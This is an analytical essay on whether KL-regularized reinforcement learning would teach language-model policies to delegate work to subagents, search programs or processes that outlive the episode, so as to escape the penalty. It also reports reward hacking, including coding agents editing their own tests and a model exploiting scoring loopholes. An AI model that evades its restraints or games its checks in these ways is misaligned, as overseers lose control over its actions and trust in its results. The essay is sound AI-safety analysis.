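# Whether KL-regularized reinforcement learning would actually discover delegation strategies

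## The question and the ideas it rests on

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a model to earn more reward while penalizing it for drifting away from the model it started as. Developers of large language models use it widely. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. People who work on AI safety are interested in the penalty because it seems to limit how strange a trained model's behaviour can become.

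That limit has a gap, because the penalty applies only to what the model itself does, and a model that can run code or start other models can have something else do its work. Delegation means getting reward by having another optimizing process do the work, and it may bring a large reward with only a small penalty. Whether the best policy under the penalty includes delegation is a mathematical question, separate from whether training would ever find it. If the model almost never delegates at the start, training has very little delegation to reinforce, and the reward for delegating may come late or rarely.

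### The training objective

Suppose a developer trains a language model to draw up school timetables. The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over actions or texts given a situation. Given a request, it might start filling in a table nine times in ten and start writing a script one time in ten. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, say 1 for a timetable without clashes and 0 for any other. A rollout is one sampled attempt, from the request to the finished timetable. The episode is the span of interaction whose reward counts for that rollout, so if it ends at submission, a clash that a teacher notices a week later doesn't affect the reward. The reference model is the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, notes that it is usually a frozen copy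 of the starting model.

For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, the divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)],

where the average runs over texts y that π itself produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference model opens with a script one time in ten, and the trained policy does so every time but otherwise writes as before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. Giving up scripts altogether would cost only about 0.1. The measure is lopsided in this way because it averages over the policy's own behaviour: taking up a rare habit is expensive, and dropping one is cheap.

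Training then aims to maximize

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

the average reward minus the divergence times a coefficient β. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". At β = 0.1, opening with a script every time costs 0.23, so the switch beats staying put only if it lifts the average reward by more than that.

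Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added such a penalty when they trained language models on human judgements, to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the errors in that reward. In the common setup, which the book also describes, the score usually comes at the end of the text, while the penalty applies to each token (a word or piece of a word) as the policy writes it.

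Real systems do not always optimize the objective as written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four ways of implementing the KL term and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. In another, the gradient of the penalty averages to zero, so training should behave roughly as if there were no penalty. Claims about what the KL penalty permits therefore apply to the intended objective, and a given training run may restrain the policy less.

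### Quantilizers, the penalty's theoretical relative

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to stay near trusted behaviour. A quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, then ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer asked for a timetable would pick at random from the best tenth of the timetables a human planner might produce.

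Quantilization is attractive because it puts a hard cap on the probability of each action. A q-quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution D does, which Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The cap always holds, but Carey shows that a guarantee of good performance also requires adequate demonstrations and a limit on how far the stated goal can underrate an action. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the stated goal, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

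*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (Taylor, writing as jessicata, 2016) places the KL penalty and the penalty that leads to quantilizers in one family, indexed by a parameter α. At α = 1 the penalty is the KL divergence, an average of log-ratios between the two distributions. As α goes to infinity, the penalty becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between them, and the best response to it is a quantilizer.

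Limiting the average divergence from the reference model treats rare actions very differently from limiting the maximum. If the reference model gives an action a one-in-a-million chance, a 0.01-quantilizer will take it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. A KL-penalized policy may take it nearly every time if the extra reward exceeds a penalty of about 13.8β. Taylor gives the example of a Sudoku that an AI can solve, but not in the way a human would. The quantilizer will probably leave the puzzle unsolved, while the KL-penalized system could routinely use its nonhuman method, and delegation could be such a method.

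### The worry, premise by premise

The argument that delegation slips past the penalty has three premises, and they are not equally secure.

By definition, the KL penalty scores only the policy's own actions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on the limits of KL penalties, defines the divergence over the actions a policy takes in the states it reaches, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes it as a sum of log π(a) − log π_ref(a) over the steps of an attempt. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses. The environment follows the same rules whichever model is acting, so the response probabilities cancel in the ratio between the attempt's probability under the policy and under the reference model. A successor is an optimizing process that the policy creates and whose own actions the penalty does not score.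 The policy encounters it only through the environment's responses.

Creating an optimizer may take few actions, but this is an empirical question and depends on the optimizer. Starting a subagent can take one sentence. A program that shuffles lessons at random and keeps the improvements takes perhaps twenty lines. Once the program is begun, the reference model would itself write most of those lines, so the KL penalty comes mainly from the decision to begin. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal reason to expect simple strategies to incur a small penalty. It considers a reference model that is an ideal Bayesian predictor of trusted humans. Such a predictor cannot rule out simple behaviour in unprecedented situations, even behaviour that the humans would never show. So after any unprecedented event, there is a policy with near-maximal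 reward whose total divergence from the reference model stays under a bound that does not grow with how long the policy acts. The theorem is not about successors, and language models only approximate such a predictor. A successor that needs new data, a training run and extensive debugging may also take hundreds of unusual decisions, each of which adds to the penalty.

The KL penalty does not apply to the optimizer's later actions. In the timetable example, suppose the reference model would almost never write the best timetable unaided. A policy that learns to write it directly incurs a penalty for every improbable entry. If the policy instead starts a script that compares a million candidates, and then copies out the winner, it incurs little penalty beyond that for starting the script, because the reference model, given the same output, would copy the winner too.

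The forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a similar point from the practical side. The opening question notes that training methods limit the change in actions, when the aim is to limit the change in outcomes. One reply suggests that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the prose natural but doing little to regularize long-term plans. This is an intuition without experimental support, but it fits the algebra.

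All three premises concern price. They leave open whether delegation pays, and whether a policy in training would ever come upon it.

### Satisficers, and Gillen's reply

The worry is older than the use of KL penalties to train large language models. It first concerned the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility clears a threshold rather than looking for the best one. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagined one that wants nine paperclips and stops once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. Such an agent may have reason to turn itself into a maximiser of the same utility function, even though it looks safe. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so the expected utility with one at work is at least as high as with the satisficer. If some complicated strategy would meet the threshold, then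 becoming a maximiser that carries out the strategy would meet it too, and this may be easier for an agent that can rewrite itself.

A commenter gave a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down, ten. As a satisficer she would have to accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, short of her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to 9. Another commenter objected that the problem is in the definition of a satisficer, because an agent whose utility function stops rising at nine paperclips has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility.

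The version closest to the KL penalty involves building a second agent. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong pointed out that an AI told to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can create a subagent without that limit, as long as creating it fits within the limit. A KL penalty is the same kind of restriction, because it constrains the policy but not anything the policy creates.

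The satisficer argument does not carry over directly to KL-regularized reinforcement learning. According to the wiki page *Mild optimization*, a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximiser, and its rule does not favour one over the other. Reinforcement learning does favour whatever earns more reward, while the KL penalty counteracts this in proportion to how unusual the step is. The result therefore depends on how much reward delegation adds and how rare it was to begin with.

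Quantilizers seemed to avoid this problem. MIRI observed that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted reference distribution, the quantilizer will avoid doing so. A later forum post, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, strengthened this case. Quantilizing is the best response for an agent whose only belief about the errors in its utility function is that they are small on average under the reference distribution, and the post argues that such an agent has no incentive to rewrite itself into a plain maximizer.

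Jeremy Gillen, who had earlier written *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), replied that the answer depends mainly on the assumption about errors. Let U be the proxy that the agent optimizes, V the true utility and ν the reference distribution, and suppose that the average of |U − V| under ν is at most ε. Suppose also that a plan to build an optimizer scores 1 on the proxy but is truly worth 0. Its error is 1, so ν must give it a probability of at most ε to keep the average within the bound. If ε is one in ten thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose that plan at most one time in a hundred. An ordinary quantilizer is stable in the sense that it will almost never get around its own restraint by building something that lacks it. Gillen argued that the same holds when it samples its actions one at a time, each given the ones before.

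Gillen did not think the bound would be easy to get. Simple distributions over plans do not separate the plans that create optimizers from the rest, so plans that create optimizers may make up most of the top-ranked slice. The argument covers only harmful delegation, because a plan that builds a benign optimizer has a small error and the bound allows it to be common. The argument also depends on the quantilizer's cap, which the KL penalty lacks. A KL-penalized policy can raise that one-in-ten-thousand plan to near certainty with a penalty of about 9.2β. Base probability, the probability that the reference model gives to a behaviour before training, is still important under the KL penalty.

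### Three grades of delegation

Delegation covers acts of very different difficulty, and evidence about an easy one may have little bearing on a hard one. In grade (a), the easiest, the policy calls a subagent that the designers have supplied. The policy writes a short instruction, perhaps "schedule the science classes", and another model instance does the work. In grade (b), the policy builds the optimizer itself during the episode by writing a search program or training a model. In grade (c), it starts a process that continues after the episode ends, such as a background job that keeps revising timetables after the policy has handed in its own.

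Delegation is hard to distinguish from ordinary tool use. Armstrong thought a subagent was almost impossible to define, and asked whether a corporation or an employee would count. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a thermostat, which steers one part of the world towards a chosen temperature.

A harder case is the SAT solver, a program that searches, often on a huge scale, for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The penalty scores none of its steps. Whether a process searches for the thing that earns the reward is a better test than whether the penalty scores its steps, because the penalty doesn't score a pocket calculator's steps either. A policy that plans the timetable itself and runs the solver to check whether six classes fit into two rooms is using a tool. If the policy instead encodes the whole timetable as a formula and submits whatever comes back, the solver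 is doing the search for the rewarded answer. This is a mild form of grade (b), because the solver works on one formula and then halts.

### Five conditions for discovery

For reinforcement learning to turn delegation from a rarity into a habit, five things have to be true.

1. Delegation earns more than direct work. If the policy can already write a timetable without clashes, a search program adds nothing to the reward.
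2. Training samples it. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the policy does in its rollouts, and a strategy that never turns up in any of them gets no reinforcement.
3. The reward arrives inside the episode. A search program that finishes after the deadline earns nothing, and a grade (c) process counts only for what it brings in before the end.
4. Credit reaches the decision. The reward comes after many actions, and training has to strengthen the choice to delegate along with, or ahead of, the steps around it. This is the problem of credit assignment.
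5. The gain survives the penalty. The extra reward has to exceed β times the divergence that delegating adds.

If any of them fails, reinforcement learning will not establish the habit. A trained policy might still delegate, either because the reference model already did or because delegation was a side effect of some other behaviour that training rewarded.

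## What the best KL-regularized policy does and why training may miss it

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows how much extra reward delegation needs to outweigh the penalty. For a request x, the best policy gives each text y the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy starts from what the reference model would write, multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescales the result. A small β makes that factor steep, while a large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged.

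The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) cancels the reference terms and leaves

β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals π*. Maximizing the objective therefore means bringing the policy as close as possible to π*. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models.

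Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes Z and gives the odds between them:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If the two texts earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay where the reference model had them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for every value of β, so weakening the penalty does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward. The best policy therefore shifts the odds towards delegation only where delegation earns more. Suppose the reference model writes a clash-free timetable by hand three times in ten, and gets one from a search script once in ten thousand attempts. If both earn a reward of 1, the best policy rarely fails, but it still works by hand 3,000 times for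 every time it runs the script.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same result by splitting the divergence into parts. Let q be the reference model's probability of success and z the trained policy's. One part depends only on q and z, and the others measure how far the trained policy has changed the mix of answers within the successes and within the failures. When every success has reward 1 and every failure has reward 0, changing either mix increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The best policy therefore keeps the reference model's mixes and raises z until log[z(1−q)/(q(1−z))] = 1/β.

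Delegation complicates the formula because the policy does not control what a successor sends back. When the environment responds at random, the reward in the formula must be replaced by the average of what the policy can earn after the response, minus any later penalties. A subagent that fails half the time for reasons the policy can't influence is worth about 0.5. Direct work that fails half the time can be worth far more, because the policy chooses every word of it. The best policy moves its probability onto the successful half, for a penalty of only β log 2. A real network may fall short of this ideal because it cannot tell in advance which of its answers are right.

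### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.05 and the reference model delegates once in ten million rollouts, so p = 10⁻⁷. Delegation earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The exponential factor is then e²⁰, or about 485 million. Multiplying it by the base odds gives about 48.5 to 1, so the best policy delegates about 98 per cent of the time.

If we draw a million rollouts from the reference model, the chance that at least one contains a delegation is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10 per cent. A million is realistic, since Lambert shows the reward curve of a public run of about a million episodes on the open model OLMo-2-7B. In about nine out of ten samples of this size, every rollout would earn 0. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better outcomes with worse ones, so it would have nothing to learn from, even though the best policy almost always delegates.

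The optimal policy delegates less if direct work already earns a high reward. Suppose every direct attempt earns 0.8, perhaps because the reward gives partial credit for a timetable with a few clashes. Delegation then earns only 0.2 more, and the factor falls to e⁴, or about 55. The optimal odds of delegating fall to about 5 in a million, so even perfect training would leave delegation rare.

A direct success rate of 80 per cent would be even less favourable to delegation than a partial score of 0.8. If eight direct attempts in ten earn 1 and the others earn 0, the best policy can shift towards the successful attempts. Delegation has no advantage over those attempts, so its odds stay near one in eight million. The average direct score alone therefore does not determine how much the best policy favours delegation.

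GX-Chen and colleagues give the value of β at which the optimal policy gives two answers equal probability. It is the difference in reward divided by the difference in the logarithms of the answers' base probabilities. They checked this in a small simulation with two good answers, one earning 0.75 and the other, less common under the reference model, earning 1. The predicted switch was at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10. For delegation with p = 10⁻⁷ and an advantage of 0.2, the switch comes at about 0.012.

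Many training runs use a β well below that. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used, and at that setting an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. A behaviour with a base probability of one in ten million needs an advantage of only 0.016 to become the preferred one. When β is small, the optimal policy therefore puts nearly all its probability on the approach with the highest reward. If several approaches earn the same reward, the one that was most common under the base policy remains the most common. A reward difference of one or two hundredths can determine whether the optimum includes delegation.

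A developer could also change the reward so that rare answers are not at a disadvantage. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to each good answer that offsets its rarity under the reference model, which makes all sufficiently good answers equally probable at the optimum. A delegation strategy that scored only as well as direct work could then become common. But the bonus goes only to answers that appear in a sampled batch, so it cannot help a strategy that has never been sampled.

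### The two costs of rarity

If the reference policy delegates with probability p, a policy that always delegates incurs a KL penalty of β·log(1/p), and the average number of rollouts up to the first delegation is 1/p. As p falls, the number of rollouts grows much faster than the penalty. With β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for delegation and 0 for everything else, the two compare as follows.

| Base probability of delegating | Penalty for always delegating | Share of delegation at the optimum | Average rollouts to the first delegation |
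|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.58 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.81 | 98% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.04 | 33% | 1 billion |

The penalty triples from the top row to the bottom, while the number of rollouts grows a millionfold. This difference matters most for strategies that need several unusual steps. Suppose a policy must write a search program and then wait for it, and the reference model does each once in a thousand times. The penalties for the two steps add up to 0.69, which a reward of 1 outweighs. But the probabilities multiply to one in a million, so the first success takes a million rollouts on average.

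These numbers apply if the policy keeps sampling as the reference model does. But training changes the policy from the first update. As the policy learns to do a task directly, it may delegate more or less often before delegation has earned any reward. A later section covers how often the policy would try delegation during training.

### What the penalty does after the first success

Suppose that a delegation does turn up and earns a high reward. The KL penalty does almost nothing to stop training from reinforcing it. Shah and colleagues give the gradient of the divergence as

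E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))·∇log π(y)].

When the policy equals the reference model, the log-ratio is zero for every text, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. The first update from the reference model is therefore the same as it would be with no penalty.

The KL penalty for making delegation more likely starts at zero and rises as delegation becomes more common. If delegation has risen from a base probability p to a probability q, the marginal penalty per unit of probability is β·log[q(1−p)/(p(1−q))]. At β = 0.05, this is 0.12 once delegation is ten times as common as it was at the start, and 0.35 once it is a thousand times as common. Growth stops when the marginal penalty equals the reward advantage. With an advantage of 0.2, that happens after a 55-fold increase, which is why the optimum in the second version of the example is 5 in a million.

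The restraint can be much weaker in practice. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to each request and rewards each one relative to the group. Its usual KL term pulls on each sampled token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the strength of this pull as β(π_ref/π − 1). The pull is also zero at the start, but as a token becomes more common, it levels off at β, while the correct gradient keeps growing with the logarithm of the increase.

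For a single decision, GRPO's term gives the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when the policy rarely gives answers that the reference model often gives. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this reversed penalty, in which each answer y has probability β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where R(y) is its reward and Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example where direct work earns 0.8, this formula gives direct work a probability of 0.05/0.2, or one quarter, and delegation the other three quarters. The intended penalty would have held delegation to 5 in a million. Neither penalty makes the first delegation easier to find.

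### How current training uses the penalty

Developers set β in different ways. Lambert recounts that Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments used a controller that raised β when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below it. Later recipes use a small constant β, and many recent ones have no KL penalty.

Some recipes keep the KL penalty. Lambert reports that open-instruct, an open-source training library, uses a constant β of 0.05, the value in the worked example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its large open models, describes GRPO training with a KL term corrected to give the right gradient. The company found that the best penalty strength varies by task, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics.

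Others weaken the KL penalty as training proceeds. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training models to write database queries with β set to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. The early penalty was meant to keep the model trying different things. Without any penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving sooner. For a behaviour with p = 10⁻⁷, this schedule would lower the reward advantage needed at the optimum from about 0.08 to 0.016 and then to zero.

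Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead vary the penalty by problem in *The Choice of Divergence*. They sample answers before training to find which problems the model already solves reliably. They keep a divergence term on those problems and remove it on the rest, because it can hold the policy back from better solutions. This method would therefore remove the penalty where delegation is most likely to earn extra reward, on problems the model cannot solve directly.

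Another option is to change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate training and shrink the policy updates. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which resets the divergence to zero. The KL term then penalizes divergence from a model that already has the policy's new behaviors.

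Repeatedly resetting the reference model can undo the restraint completely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if each stage reaches its optimum, stage i ends at the policy that a penalty of β/i would have produced with the original reference model. In the example with an advantage of 0.2, every stage multiplies the odds of delegating by 55. The odds rise from one in ten million to 5 in a million, 3 in ten thousand, 1.6 in a hundred, nearly even, and finally 48.5 to 1 after the fifth stage. No stage involves a large penalty. The calculation assumes that training finds the optimum each time, which would take tens of millions of rollouts in the first stage.

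Recipes for training agents increasingly drop the KL penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open model built for coding and agent work, says the model's reasoning training omits the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0).

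*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that at β = 0 the objective does not refer to the starting model. Any policy that always earns the full reward is then optimal, whether or not it delegates. The training process determines which of these policies the model learns, and it still favours those close to the starting model. Lambert cites experiments in which reinforcement learning settled on solutions close to the original model even without an explicit penalty, because it learns from the model's own samples. This is a reason to expect training to stay with direct work where direct work can earn the full reward.

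Many of these recipes do limit how far the policy moves from the version of the model that generated the current batch of rollouts. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty of this kind from GRPO made errors increase over training on tasks with a rare reward at the end. Limiting each step stabilizes learning, but over many steps the policy can still move any distance from the starting model. The delegation worry is about a penalty on that total distance, which is often absent when training agents, the models that have the tools to delegate. Without it, whether agents learn to delegate depends on the reward, the sampling and the assignment of credit.

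How rollouts are sampled could matter more for discovery than β does. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes sampling only from the more probable tokens, so that training avoids extremely improbable ones. If delegation begins with a single token that the model almost never writes, this sampling reduces that token's probability to zero. Delegation could still arise through a series of moderately unusual choices.

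### When training departs from the optimum

At the optimum, equally rewarded behaviours keep the same relative odds they had under the reference policy. Training makes many small updates to a single network, and those updates need not preserve these odds. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured departures from this rule in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. The paper studied reward hacking, which means earning reward by satisfying the scoring procedure rather than doing the task it was meant to measure.

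The task was single-digit multiplication. It had 64 prompts, one for each pair of numbers from 2 to 9, and 100 possible answers, the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the verifier, the program that assigns the reward, accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string. Li, Pandey and Chen varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from every prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one. The verifier accepted the same share of wrong answers throughout.

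The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it gave the correct answer 44 per cent of the time, and about 13 per cent of its rewarded answers were wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen call this second figure the hack fraction and average it over the prompts.

The proof that the optimum preserves the hack fraction follows in one step from the formula for π*. The correct answer and the accepted wrong answer to a prompt both earn 1, so π* multiplies their probabilities under the reference model by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. This factor cancels in the hack fraction, which is the probability of the wrong answer divided by the probability of all accepted answers. The best policy gives far more accepted answers than the reference model, but the same proportion of them are wrong, whatever the value of β. Numerical checks for β between 0.05 and 2 agreed with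 this to within about one part in a hundred million.

Ordinary training, without a KL penalty, did change the proportion. When each prompt had its own wrong string, the hack fraction fell from 0.128 to 0.025. When all prompts shared one wrong string, it ended at 0.160 on average, but the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and their median was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs with a shared wrong string, by 0.60 on average. With GRPO, the average increase was 0.66.

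Sharing parameters was the cause. Every update changes the same weights, so a reward for the string 57 on one prompt can make 57 more likely on others. A prompt where 57 scores below the model's average has the opposite effect. To test this, Li, Pandey and Chen trained a separate copy of the network on each prompt. The number of prompts that shared a wrong string then had almost no effect, and the copies reached 96 per cent accuracy even when all the prompts shared it.

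The analysis also suggests when sharing will help a behaviour. In a simplified version of the model, a wrong answer gains on the correct one when the fraction of prompts that accept it exceeds the policy's current pass rate, which is the share of the policy's answers that earn reward. The pass rate rises during training, so the same answer can gain early and lose later. This condition is only a rough guide, because other effects of sharing were about as large as the one it describes. Step size also mattered, since training with the Adam optimizer at the two highest learning rates amplified even the wrong strings that only one prompt accepted.

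Adding a KL penalty moved the policy back towards the optimum's proportions, which was not always an improvement because the penalty preserves good and bad proportions alike. With a separate wrong string for each prompt, training had been reducing the hack fraction by 0.104. Raising β to 0.3 stopped this reduction and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Any strong penalty would cause part of this loss in accuracy, since at β = 0.3 the optimum multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by only about 28.

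Shared errors also made some verifier repairs far more valuable than others. Starting from the same model, Li, Pandey and Chen fixed 64 verifier errors by removing either the one wrong string accepted for every prompt or the 64 separate wrong strings. Removing the shared string gave higher final accuracy than removing the separate ones, by 8 points at the standard learning rate and 38 at the higher one.

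Training might amplify delegation in the same way as a widely shared wrong answer, although this is an inference that the study did not test. A call to a subagent looks much the same whether the task is a timetable or a tax return. If such calls earn reward on many tasks, the updates could reinforce one another, and a habit learned on one task could spread to others. Under the simplified condition, this would be most likely early in training, while the model still fails at most tasks and delegation would succeed at many of them.

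The same analysis gives two reasons for caution. First, the push that a behaviour gets from other prompts is proportional to how often the model already produces it there, so the push is negligible for a behaviour with a probability of one in ten million. Sharing could therefore spread delegation quickly once training samples it regularly, but would do little to produce the first examples. Second, even without sharing, training tends to favour the more common of two equally rewarded answers. Where direct work earns the same reward, this would make delegation rarer relative to direct work than it is under the optimal policy. The experiment is also very different from agent training, because its answers were two digits long and the researchers planted the wrong strings in the model beforehand.

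### Do current objectives disfavour unexpected plans?

The opening post of the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that the history of reinforcement learning algorithms is somewhat reassuring, because it shows a trend against models that do something extremely unexpected to get a high reward. Early methods raised the probability of actions in proportion to their reward. Later ones compare each action's reward with what the model would normally achieve, and limit how much the policy can change in one update.

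The post illustrates this with a thought experiment about a wish-granting machine that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so by blowing the building up. It argues that a model trained to carry people out through the front door will generally not cause an explosion, even if it expects a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have succeeded for it before. The post adds that the model's propensity to cause an explosion is reduced but not zero.

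That exception is the important part of the argument for delegation. The objective does not rule out an unexpected plan that succeeds, and limits on each update only slow its growth. In GLM-5's training, a reward stops pushing up a token's probability once it is 28 per cent higher than when the model sampled the token. If a behaviour's probability grew by 28 per cent at every update, it would go from one in ten million to near certainty in about 66 updates. But each update needs fresh examples of the behaviour, and at the start there are almost none.

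The commenter who thought the KL penalty works mostly on sentences adds that a model can still blatantly hack its reward, and will write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to the hack. Some coding agents, for example, have hacked their rewards by learning to edit their own tests.

Taken literally, this view understates the penalty, which adds up over the whole rollout. If a plan consists of twenty choices, each of which the reference model would make half the time, its base probability is about one in a million. Carrying it out every time incurs a penalty of 13.9β, the same as for a single one-in-a-million choice. But at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.69, which a reward of 1 would outweigh, and no individual sentence has to look strange. Because the penalty depends only on how unlikely the reference model was to choose the plan, an unusual way of laying out a timetable incurs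 the same penalty as an equally unlikely decision to launch another optimizer.

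## Whether building an optimizer earns more than doing the task directly

Delegation must earn more than direct work for training to favour it, and the reward gap is the size of that advantage:

Δ = E[r | delegation] − E[r | no delegation],

where both averages refer to the same policy, the same task and the same limits on time and computing. The coefficient β then determines how far a given gap shifts the odds of delegating. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 minus what direct work already earns.

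A policy's ordinary behaviour is poor evidence of whether delegating earns more than doing the task directly. A policy that delegates mainly its hardest jobs may score worse on those than on the jobs it does itself, even if delegating helped every time. The answer also depends on which resources are limited. An orchestrator with twenty subagents can use far more computing in an hour than a policy working alone, so it may earn more when only time is limited and less when spending is limited.

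### When a search loop pays

Suppose a policy has one hour to tune a program, and one in a thousand combinations of settings makes the program fast enough to earn a reward of 1. Checking a combination automatically takes two seconds. Working by hand, the policy spends a minute on each attempt, mostly on reading the last result and choosing what to try next, so it makes 60 attempts. If its guesses are five times as likely to work as random ones, each has a 1 in 200 chance, and the policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/200)^60, or 26 per cent.

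The policy could instead spend ten minutes writing a loop that tries combinations at random. The remaining 50 minutes allow 1,500 tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,500, or 78 per cent. If a bug ruins the loop one time in ten, that chance drops to 70 per cent, and the reward gap is 0.44.

Changing one assumption at a time can make the gap negative.

| Case | Success by hand | Success with the loop | Reward gap |
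|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 26% | 70% | +0.44 |
| Each check takes five minutes | 5% | 1% | −0.04 |
| Good combinations are ten times as common | 95% | 90% | −0.05 |
| Guesses are fifty times as good as random | 95% | 70% | −0.25 |

If each check takes five minutes, the policy and the search loop both get ten tries, and the policy chooses its tries better. A search loop therefore earns more reward than doing the task directly when there are many candidates to try and an automatic scorer can check them quickly. The loop's advantage shrinks if it takes time to set up, has bugs, or the policy can already do the task well.

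Competitions to train small neural networks quickly come close to the favourable case. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models modified a network so that it would reach 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as quickly as possible. Anthropic's Fable 5 stood out both for speed and for exploiting loopholes in the task. Fast scoring makes it easier to search for good solutions, but also for flaws in the scoring. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs, some lasting eight days, by 18 models on a similar contest with a small language model. The company liked the tight feedback but was not strongly convinced that methods found this way would be useful in real model training.

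### Subagents on large programming tasks

A task's length can also be a reason to delegate. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and each subagent starts with an empty context. Building a whole program should therefore favour delegation, because the task is long and has many parts to divide among subagents.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one setup, the agent worked alone. In the other, an added sentence allowed the main agent to run up to twenty subagents at once and let it decide how many to use and how to divide the work. The score was the share of hidden tests that the finished program passed. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo gives the agent only a written specification of a software library, while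 ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program to be rebuilt, which the agent can run and compare with its own.

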